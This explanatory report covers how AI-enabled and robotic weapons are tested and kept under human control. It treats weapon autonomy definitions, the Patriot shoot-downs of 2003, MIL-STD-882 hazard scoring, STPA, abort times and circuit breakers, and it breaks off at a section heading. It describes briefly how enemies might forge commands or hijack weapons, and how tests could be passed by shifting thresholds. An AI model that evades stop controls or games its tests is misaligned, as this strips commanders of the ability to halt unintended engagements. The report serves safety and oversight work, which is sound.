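# Testing standards, fail-safes and circuit breakers for keeping AI-enabled and robotic military systems under control

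## What it means to keep a weapon under control

Armed forces use software to steer missiles, aim guns, fly drones and draw up lists of targets. Such a system is under control when it does what its commander intended, within the limits the commander set, and somebody can stop it if it does not. The purpose of control is to prevent unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the operator or commander did not mean to attack.

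Testing standards set out what developers must show before troops use a system. A fail-safe is a design feature that puts a system into a less harmful state when part of it fails. A circuit breaker is a preset rule that halts one or more systems when a measured quantity passes a threshold, until someone with authority restarts them. None of these safeguards eliminates all risk. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy also known as Directive 3000.09, defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

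### Three types of weapon

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The American definitions, the most widely used in public debate, classify weapons by who picks the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machinery is.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some of these weapons fly without human supervision. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described one to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot judges that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and launches a radar-homing missile. After a certain distance the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, even if that radar is on top of a hospital.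 The missile still counts as semi-autonomous, partly because of how people use it. The pilot chose the radar, and crews follow procedures meant to ensure that nothing else is in the seeker's view when it switches on.

Drones that complete their own final approach are usually semi-autonomous too. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between Ukrainian pilots and their drones, and some Ukrainian drones can now fly the last kilometre alone. If the pilot has already picked the target, such as a truck, the drone is semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if its software could abandon that truck and pick another vehicle from an onboard library of permitted targets.

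Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack radar emitters this way since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence has also called the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, autonomous, but it is less clear how much the V2U does unaided. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks Russia as the closest to a drone that plans, navigates, finds and strikes entirely by itself, but says nobody has fielded one.

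An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon system monitored by a person who can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that identifies the threats and shoots at them. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s, many of them running on fixed rules. People in the field often say that a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", a supervised one has a human "on the loop", and an unsupervised autonomous one has the human "out of the loop".

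The same hardware can move between types. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still approve each attack. A target group can also break up after the operator selects it. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a specific group. If the tanks have scattered for cover twenty minutes later and the swarm hunts for them one by one, it is hard to say whether the operator or the software selected those targets.

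### Autonomy in command software

Software now also shapes attacks well before anyone launches a weapon. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence feeds for US commanders and speeds up their targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an Army corps in which 20 people using Maven did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and give commanders options within seconds, according to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled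 Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). Officials say humans still decide on targets.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not software that only makes recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, think this is a mistake because the software narrows the options before a human sees them. In their example, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. When the target starts to move, the analyst asks for new options, and the software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius. A human approves the strike, but the software has framed every part of the decision. CSIS would go further and redefine "autonomous weapon system" to include any software able to select targets and direct force without an operator.

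The test team's job gets larger whichever definition wins. A missile can fly where its crew sent it and still kill the wrong people because the target list was wrong, and trials of the missile would never reveal the fault. The team has to compare the software's confidence levels and harm estimates with the facts on the ground. It has to find out whether analysts who work through hundreds of targets a day notice a bad one. It also has to test the parts together, since an error in one system becomes an input to the next. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warns of such cascades across weapons, command systems and networks. A Department of Defense (2024) manual sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems generally, not only weapons. The gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways point to is in the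 weapons directive.

### Predicting, bounding and stopping

A definition of control therefore has to cover a missile that nobody supervises, a gun with a sailor at the switch, and a database that thousands of analysts share. Control is easier to work with when divided into three abilities: predicting what a system will do, limiting where and when it can do it, and stopping it.

Prediction means knowing before launch how the system will behave in the conditions it will meet. Testing is mainly done to find this out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, includes two terms relevant to prediction. Reliability is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is maintaining a level of performance in varied conditions, including some outside those the designers intended.

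Bounding means placing limits that hold even when the prediction turns out wrong. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, to break off or get further input from an operator. Fail-safes enforce many of these limits. For example, a drone that loses its navigation signal may be unable to tell whether it is still inside its permitted area, and a fail-safe can make it hold fire or disarm. Testing is also necessary, because a limit that nobody has tried to break may not hold.

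Stopping a weapon means aborting an attack or deactivating a system already in use. The White House memorandum's definition of controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, comes closest to this. A person who wants to stop a weapon needs a working link to it and enough time to act, but militaries most want autonomy when jamming cuts the link or events move too fast for a person to intervene. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, makes the same objection, that the human who might have caught the error is absent where autonomy is most useful.

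One safeguard is a circuit breaker, a stopping rule set in advance so that a halt does not have to wait for someone to notice the problem. A force might ground every drone of one model once confirmed misidentifications pass a set number. This also bounds the harm a single fault can do across the whole force. But the halt order must reach the drones, or the rule must run on board.

Strength in one ability can partly make up for weakness in another. A crew that fires a radar-homing missile cannot supervise it after launch, so the crew relies on prediction and on the seeker's narrow field of view. A Phalanx crew can accept more uncertainty about any single shot if the operator can react in time.

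### The vocabulary of testing

Directive 3000.09 calls for rigorous verification and validation of these weapons, though its glossary defines neither word. In ordinary engineering use, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in real conditions. Suppose a specification calls for a drone that recognises a certain tank at 500 metres in daylight. A drone that does this passes verification, but it can still fail validation if enemy crews park under netting and move at dusk. The Department of Defense also uses "test" for the measurements and "evaluation" for the judgment about what they mean.

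The operating envelope is the set of targets, places, times, weather and enemy actions for which testers have shown that a system works. If a commander uses the system outside its envelope, it may still work, but the commander has no test evidence that it will.

A safe state is the condition a system enters after a failure, such as holding fire, returning or disarming. Whether it is safe depends on the situation. A ship's gun that holds fire will not hit a passing airliner, but it leaves the crew exposed to any incoming missiles.

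### Why learned software is harder to assure

Older weapons software follows rules that people wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats such rule-based AI as "just software", to which standard software testing methods apply. In machine learning, developers instead show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and the model's procedure develops through this training. A model that recognises objects in images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and engineers cannot tell what most of them mean by inspecting them.

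Verification is the first problem, because there is no complete specification to check the system against. Nobody can write down what a tank looks like from every angle, in every light and behind every kind of foliage, which is why developers turned to examples. They can specify a score, such as the share of test images the model must label correctly, but not the behaviour that produces it.

A model's behaviour also changes in conditions its training data did not cover. An engineer who test-fires a conventional artillery shell at 10 and 20 kilometres can use physics to estimate how it will perform at 15. The Department of Defense concedes that machine learning lacks a comparable underlying theory, which makes it hard to predict performance in untested conditions. A model that recognises tanks in snow and in sand may fail in mud. ARI stresses that performance declines without warning, because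 wrong outputs can still carry high confidence, so an operator sees nothing amiss. Software that plans attacks has a similar weakness. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example that a system rewarded in training for following existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

Drones that run the same model can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 drones each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of misidentifying a certain vehicle. If their errors are independent, the force should expect about ten mistakes and will rarely see more than twenty. If all the drones run the same model and the error depends on something they all encounter, such as a new camouflage pattern, the average is still ten, but 99 times out of 100 there are no mistakes, and the other time all 1,000 drones misidentify the vehicle. Real fleets will fall somewhere between these extremes. Copies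 of rule-based software also share bugs, but an engineer can usually find the faulty line and work out which situations trigger it.

Frequent updates make testing harder, since test results for one version may not hold for the next. The Pentagon's testers have concluded that testing has to continue after a system enters service.

A learned system may be harder to assure than the weapon it replaces and still identify targets more accurately, and Horowitz argues that militaries have strong reasons to want weapons that work. The difficulty is showing, before troops depend on the system, that it performs well in the conditions in which they will use it.

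### Judgment or control

US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many campaigners want "meaningful human control" instead. People have long disagreed about whether the two phrases require the same thing, and UN talks in Geneva have not settled the question.

The United States defends the word "appropriate" on the grounds that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argues that the right level can differ between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. In the American view, human judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. The Phalanx shows the appeal of this view, since requiring a sailor to approve every shot would defeat the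 purpose of the gun.

Critics base their argument on the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Both judgments depend on who is present when the weapon strikes. A commander who approved the launch an hour earlier may not know who is there, and if the wrong people die, it may be hard to establish who is responsible. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* says the American standard falls "far short" of what these critics want.

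Neither phrase has an agreed definition, and Just Security complains that people use them interchangeably. But a commander's decision can meet one standard without clearly meeting the other. For example, a well-informed commander might send an autonomous weapon into a small, closely studied area for ten minutes, with no link back. That can satisfy the American phrase, but it satisfies the campaigners' phrase only if control means predicting what the weapon will do and limiting where and for how long it operates. Anyone who thinks control includes seeing the target, or being able to call off the attack, will say the commander lacks it.

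US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Whatever the human's role, a test team can measure how many seconds an operator has to call off an attack and how often trained operators succeed, but not whether that role is "appropriate" or "meaningful."

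## Listing the ways control can be lost

To check whether a weapon stays under control, a test team first needs a list of the ways control could fail. Safety engineers call each entry a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage. The natural starting point is failures that have already happened in war, exercises and earlier tests. One of the fullest public records concerns Patriot, a US Army air-defence system whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

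### The Patriot shoot-downs

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where computers classify whatever the radar detects and show it as icons on a screen. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could still defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

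Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The crew had seen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

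The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all Coalition aircraft used, and the board thought this made the accident more likely. Because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board uses "autonomous" to describe a battery operating apart from its headquarters in this way, and a human still approved the shot.

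The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were part of the problem because they were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, but the board thought they should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the Army trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system.

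*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the battery's crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. An investigator looking only for disobedience or broken parts would have found one faulty IFF set and missed most of what went wrong.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. Scharre (2016) reconstructs the sequence in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. Then one battery's computer reported an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic-fire mode, so switching to "ready" was in effect an order to fire at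 any active threat. The operator either did not know this or had forgotten it. The interceptor hit the F/A-18, possibly because its seeker happened to pick up the jet after launch.

The Defense Science Board gives a different account, in which the system classified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007) gives the same account in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study of how people and machine worked together. The difference affects what goes on the hazard list. If the computer mistook the jet for a missile, better classification might have saved the pilot. If the track was false and the interceptor found the jet by chance, the team needs to worry about interference between radars and what the "ready" switch does. Because the evidence is unclear, a sensible team would list both possibilities.

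In a third incident, between the two shoot-downs, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it, but nobody was killed.

### What the Army already knew

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The Army considered this fratricide rate of 18 percent unacceptable. But two errors were very few relative to the opportunities for error, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over or near some 60 batteries, which gave the batteries millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

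The two figures are compatible, and a test team needs both. If the computer wrongly labelled just one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms. Alongside alarms for nine real missiles, almost a third of all alarms would be false. A crew trained to trust every alarm would risk firing on friendly aircraft, even though the computer identified 99.99 percent of them correctly. The Defense Science Board similarly points out that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but friendly flights in Iraq outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

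Much of this was on record before the war. Hawley reports that operational tests had repeatedly shown the computer misclassifying what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not include the warnings. IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had also become less skilled at tracking everything else in the air because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

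Investigators disagree about how much blame belongs to the crews. The official inquiry into the F/A-18 shoot-down attributed it to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a December 2004 news report in the AI Incident Database. Hawley thinks the problem began years earlier, when designers automated most of the work without establishing what operators would still have to do or whether people could do it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and drilled them in routines. In Hawley's account, the operators largely did what they had learned from their training and the Patriot culture.

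Scharre calls the shoot-downs "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures eventually combine in ways that nobody predicted. The F/A-18 shoot-down fits this description well, since few people would have listed a false track, a forgotten firing mode and a passing jet as one hazard. The Tornado shoot-down fits it less well, because testers had already seen both misclassification and IFF failure, and Scharre accepts that better design and training could have prevented the IFF failure and the crew's excessive trust. A hazard list will always be incomplete, but the Army could have listed the main factors in the Tornado accident from its own test reports.

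### A gun, two boats and a drone fighter

In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun swung out of control while firing during a South African live-fire exercise at the Lohatla training ground, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon GDF, can aim under computer control. Early press reports suggested a software fault, but the defence ministry later blamed an undetected mechanical failure. Lohatla is therefore weak evidence about runaway software, though people often cite it as such. It is still relevant to a hazard list because a gun that can turn on its own side is dangerous whether the cause is a bad command or a broken part.

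In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stopped boat's side and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat strikes at high speed and seems to continue on its course.

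Weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, a drone vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, and the support boat's captain went into the water. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributes the Navy's troubles to software faults, communication failures and human error, and also cites poor coordination between the boats' onboard systems and external software. Neither accident involved weapons, but both are useful to a weapons team because the boats hit other boats that test crews would expect to be nearby, one under repair and one connected by a tow line.

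The best-documented case from 2026 is the crash of a YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter for the US Air Force, shortly after takeoff on 6 April. No one was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A safety review traced the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The manufacturer had designed the autopilot specially for this prototype, its president told Aviation Week in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Flights resumed after six weeks with corrected software. An autopilot that has miscalculated the weight can issue commands suited to a different aircraft, so inspecting the engine, control surfaces and wiring would not reveal the fault.

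### The causes that recur

The cases suggest seven causes for a team to work through, each with a question to ask of any new system.

| Cause | Example | Question for the hazard list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Patriot labelled a Tornado as a missile | Which friendly or civilian objects fit the target criteria? |
| Operators who trust the machine | The crew accepted the label | What else could an operator check in the time available? |
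| Software faults | An autopilot miscalculated its aircraft's weight | Which wrong value would produce a dangerous command? |
| Lost links | The Patriot battery had no data link to headquarters | What information stops arriving, and does anyone notice? |
| Use outside the operating envelope | Crews used procedures built for heavy missile attack in a sky full of friendly aircraft | How does this mission differ from the one designers assumed? |
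| Systems that interact badly | Interference created a false missile track | What happens when everything nearby is switched on? |
| Enemy interference | Jamming cuts the link to a drone | What could an enemy gain by blocking or faking a signal? |

Most accidents involve several of these at once. The Tornado would probably have survived if its IFF had worked, if the criteria had been narrower or if the crew had waited, so a team that records only one cause misses most of the lesson. Ordinary mechanical failure belongs on the list too, as Lohatla shows.

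Trust in the machine is the hardest item on the list to test, but researchers have run experiments on it that are relevant to the design of stop controls. Operators do sometimes overrule a machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for the launch of five American nuclear missiles. Scharre recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. Petrov's reason for doubting the alarm came from outside the warning system, and the Patriot crew had little information of that kind.

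A list built only from accidents would understate the risk of enemy interference, which is not known to have caused any of those above. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), written while Hall worked for the US Joint Staff, lists hacked software, false sensor data and jammed links among the ways an enemy could disable a weapon or turn it on its own side. Scharre adds that an enemy who learns how a weapon reacts can exploit the reaction without hacking any system. Opposing automated systems can also trigger each other faster than people can respond, which is a problem for circuit breakers.

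People also misidentify targets without any automation, so replacing the software with a human does not remove misidentification from the list. In March 2026, a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15Es with three missiles, shortly after an Iranian drone had killed six US troops in Kuwait, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). All six aircrew survived.

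### Scoring hazards with MIL-STD-882

The US military's standard method for ranking hazards is MIL-STD-882. The Department of Defense published the current version, revision E, as *System Safety* (2012). A change dated 27 September 2023 formed part of the Pentagon's work on reducing civilian harm. The aim, according to the reissued text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from the rest. Revision E was still in use in May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited it in a supplement to its safety rules.

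The process has eight steps. The team writes a plan, identifies hazards, scores them, chooses remedies, applies them, checks that they worked, gets an official to accept the remaining risk, and keeps the list of hazards up to date throughout the system's life. The process starts well before testing. Hall says initial safety assurance for a weapon should be complete before full engineering development begins.

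Scoring starts with severity. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work or cause at least $100,000 of damage, and anything less is negligible. The standard has separate thresholds for environmental damage.

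Next the team estimates how probable the accident is over the life of one item, such as one drone. "Frequent" means at least one chance in ten, "probable" between one in 100 and one in ten, and "occasional" between one in 1,000 and one in 100. "Remote" runs from one in a million to one in 1,000, and "improbable" is anything rarer. The 2012 revision added a sixth level, "eliminated", for hazards that can no longer occur. The two scores together give the risk level.

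| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. One weakness for autonomous weapons is that the highest severity category, "catastrophic", starts at a single death. A drone that might kill one friendly soldier is therefore in the same category as a software error that might make a thousand drones attack at once.

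Software needs different treatment, because it does not wear out like a bearing. A fault may lie unnoticed for years and then appear every time a certain condition occurs, so engineers rarely have a meaningful failure rate. They ask instead how much authority the software has, and place each function in one of five control categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls hazardous hardware, and nobody and nothing can step in soon enough to prevent an accident.
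2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but there is time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene, or the software shows a warning on which an operator must act at once.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant: the software issues a command, but something or someone else must complete it, and there are independent backups.
4. Influential: the software supplies safety information, but an operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
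5. No safety impact.

MIL-STD-882 labels software by its authority over any hazardous hardware, so its terms "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" do not match the definitions in the Pentagon's weapons directive. Under MIL-STD-882, software that decides when to release a drone's parachute could be autonomous even if the drone carries no weapons.

The team combines the category with the severity to find how much checking the software needs. The top level covers autonomous software with potentially catastrophic or critical consequences, and semi-autonomous software with potentially catastrophic ones. Engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. At the next level down they can skip analysing the code, and at the level below that they can skip the design as well. The lowest level with any safety role needs only safety tests. If the developer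 skips the required work at the top level, the hazard counts as high risk by default.

This sensibly puts the most effort where software has the most power. It works less well for machine learning, because a trained model's behaviour depends more on its parameters than on its code. A developer could complete the code analysis and still not know which objects the model will classify as tanks.

### Looking for unsafe commands

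System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), begins with commands and the information they are based on. The theory is that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact unsafely. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (2013), which Leveson supervised, contrasts STPA with methods that trace a chain of failures.

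An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. For every command, the team asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to fail to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the team works out how each dangerous case could arise. Often a controller, whether human or software, has a wrong picture of the situation.

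McCarthy's thesis applied CAST, a sister method for investigating accidents, to the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew wrongly believed they were firing at a missile, the Tornado crew wrongly believed their IFF was working, and nothing in the system alerted either crew to its mistake. McCarthy recommended that the Army reconsider letting a battery operate without its data link where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. The thesis relies heavily on the British inquiry and repeats many of its findings, so it is better evidence that CAST organises an explanation well than that CAST would have predicted the accident.

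### One lost link, two methods

In one hypothetical case, a reusable drone is hunting armoured vehicles near the front. An operator normally approves each target, but if the link drops, the drone is allowed to select and attack vehicles by itself inside its assigned area for ten minutes. A friendly patrol is driving towards that area.

Under MIL-STD-882, this accident's severity is "catastrophic". To estimate its probability, suppose the link drops on one flight in ten, friendly vehicles are in the area on one in 50 of those flights, and the software mistakes them for the enemy one time in 100. Multiplying these gives one accident in 50,000 flights. Over a life of 20 flights, each drone has a 1-in-2,500 chance of causing one. The standard classes that probability as "remote", which for a catastrophic accident makes the risk "serious". A fleet of 1,000 drones would cause an average of 0.4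 such accidents over its life. Because nobody can intervene after the link drops, the targeting software falls in the "autonomous" category and needs the most thorough checking.

The multiplication is the weak point because it assumes that losing the link is unrelated to who is nearby. Jamming is heaviest near the front, where friendly troops are, and losing the link also cuts off updates on their positions. Suppose friendly vehicles are present on one in five occasions when the link drops, and the software misidentifies them one time in 20 without the updates. The chance of an accident then rises to one in 1,000 per flight, or about 2 percent over the drone's life. That makes the hazard probable and the risk high, with about 20 accidents expected across the fleet. Nothing in the matrix shows that the first estimate was fifty times too low. McCarthy criticises probabilistic risk assessment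 for treating connected events as independent in this way.

An STPA team would go through the commands instead.

| Command | How it could become unsafe |
|---|---|
| Attack | The software gives it using a map of friendly positions that is ten minutes old |
| Abort | The operator does not send it, assuming that the drone has already turned back |
| Abort | The operator sends it in time, but it arrives after the drone has released its weapon |
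| Loiter | The drone continues until its battery dies and comes down, still armed, among the patrol |
| Resume | The link returns and the drone carries out an attack order that the operator gave before the patrol arrived |

None of these requires any part other than the link to fail, and the last can happen after the link has been repaired. A team that had written only "loss of link" on its MIL-STD-882 list might never think of that last case. The table also shows that the remedy has to cover the drone's stored orders and the operator's assumptions as well as the radio, which makes it harder to decide what a drone should do when its link fails.

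STPA does not show which row to fix first. The armed drone landing on the patrol may be a hundred times less likely than the outdated map, and a team with a limited budget needs at least a rough estimate of each likelihood. The method also depends on the diagram. If nobody draws the enemy as a possible source of commands, the team may overlook a forged "resume" signal. Careful analysts using MIL-STD-882 could find all five rows, since the standard lets them choose how to look for hazards. The practical course is to use STPA to fill the list and MIL-STD-882 to rank it, rechecking any probability obtained by multiplication.

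### A list of 565 questions

Both methods depend on what the participants think to ask. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) tried to widen the search in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a Center for Naval Analyses study. They extracted 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons and wrote each as a question.

They sorted the questions into 13 groups. Six resemble the causes above: command and control, human-machine teaming, training, the adequacy of testing, the presence of protected people and objects, and the length and area of the mission. Two cover records, one for how developers built the system and one for what it did in use. Three cover whether the mission needs autonomy, whether operators can adjust the degree of it, and whether a human is legally accountable at every moment. The last two cover common terminology and civil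 rights. The civil rights group is for systems used for something other than lethal force.

The question format lets a developer turn each question into a contract requirement that testers can check, and a commander can use the same question before a mission. For the drone, "Can the system tell how old its information about friendly forces is?" might become "The system shall not attack if its information about friendly forces is more than 60 seconds old." A tester can then give the drone 61-second-old information and see whether it holds fire.

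Stumborg and colleagues want the Pentagon to maintain the list as a standard reference, publish as much of it as possible and make such requirements mandatory. The list is good at catching issues that engineers tend to leave out, such as a gap in legal responsibility when one unit hands a drone to another. But it draws on what people have written about autonomous weapons, so it reflects what they worry about more than how often accidents happen. None of its 13 groups is devoted to enemy interference. A team could also answer all 565 questions one at a time and miss the risk of an accident like the F/A-18 shoot-down, which took a combination of a false track, a firing mode and a misunderstood switch.

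## How much testing is enough

A hazard list shows what could go wrong with a weapon. To decide whether the weapon is safe enough, a team also needs a limit on how often each accident may happen and evidence that the weapon stays below that limit. For the drone that loses its link near a friendly patrol, someone has to choose the highest acceptable rate of attacks on friendly vehicles. Testers can then work out how many trials they need to detect a drone that exceeds that rate.

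### Choosing what to measure

Testers would naturally start with the rate of unintended engagements, but its meaning depends on what they divide by. Patriot's error rate looked high when divided by targets fired on and tiny when divided by friendly flights overhead. For a drone, the best denominator is probably encounters, or times when a friendly or civilian object came into view and the drone could have attacked it. By contrast, testers could lower a rate per flight by flying the drone over empty ground.

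Testers have to count missed targets as well as mistaken strikes, because a drone that never fires would pass a test that counted only mistaken strikes. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that advises the Pentagon, published *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), which illustrates the trade-off with a radar that detects moving vehicles. Wind can make the background look like a slow vehicle. If engineers raise the detection threshold, the radar gives fewer false alarms but misses more real vehicles. A pass mark should therefore set limits for both kinds of error and require the weapon to meet them at the same setting. Otherwise a developer could pass by raising the drone's threshold for one trial and lowering it for the next.

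Abort time runs from the operator's order to the moment the weapon can no longer do harm. Testers should report the slowest aborts and the share that came too late, because an average can obscure both. If 99 aborts take two seconds each and one takes a minute, the average is still under three seconds.

The quality of a machine's decisions is much harder to measure. Middleton (2021), in *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, notes that testers have no historical measures of how well a machine perceives, reasons or decides, only measures developed for people. A pass percentage alone is not much help. Middleton gives the example of a robot vehicle that must keep a set distance from a column of crewed vehicles. The percentage of time it spends in position does not show how far out of position it was the rest of the time, or why. Middleton would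 record both the actual distance and the distance perceived by the vehicle's software throughout the mission. If the two differ, the developers should examine the vehicle's perception. If they match, the vehicle may have correctly left its position to avoid an obstacle.

Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action. They apply this division to a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Before investigators had finished, they listed several possible explanations. The software might have misclassified the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, predicted that the pedestrian would be clear of the road in time, or detected the danger and left the braking to the safety driver. Each fault needs a different repair, but engineers can't tell which one occurred by observing the crash.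 They have to record the software's internal model of its surroundings and compare it with what was there.

A system can also pass a trial for the wrong reason. A drone that holds fire beside a school bus because glare hid the bus from its camera passes the trial, but it may attack the next bus on a cloudy day, when there is no glare.

Often a person and a machine decide together, and testers should score their joint performance. Sparrow and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which software called RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy of robots. People did best when the software gave a reason for the change, such as fog. When it also gave the time it had received the information, they became overloaded and relied on the software too much.

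Good technical scores may not predict mission success, so the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advises developers to keep revising their measures with testers and operators. Some requirements may never be quantifiable. Wallin and Reddie (2023) point out in *Time to Act* that compliance with international law has no rigorous mathematical definition that testers can use. Testers can count attacks on marked ambulances, but they cannot determine through a trial how many civilian deaths a particular target would justify.

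### The zero-failure rule

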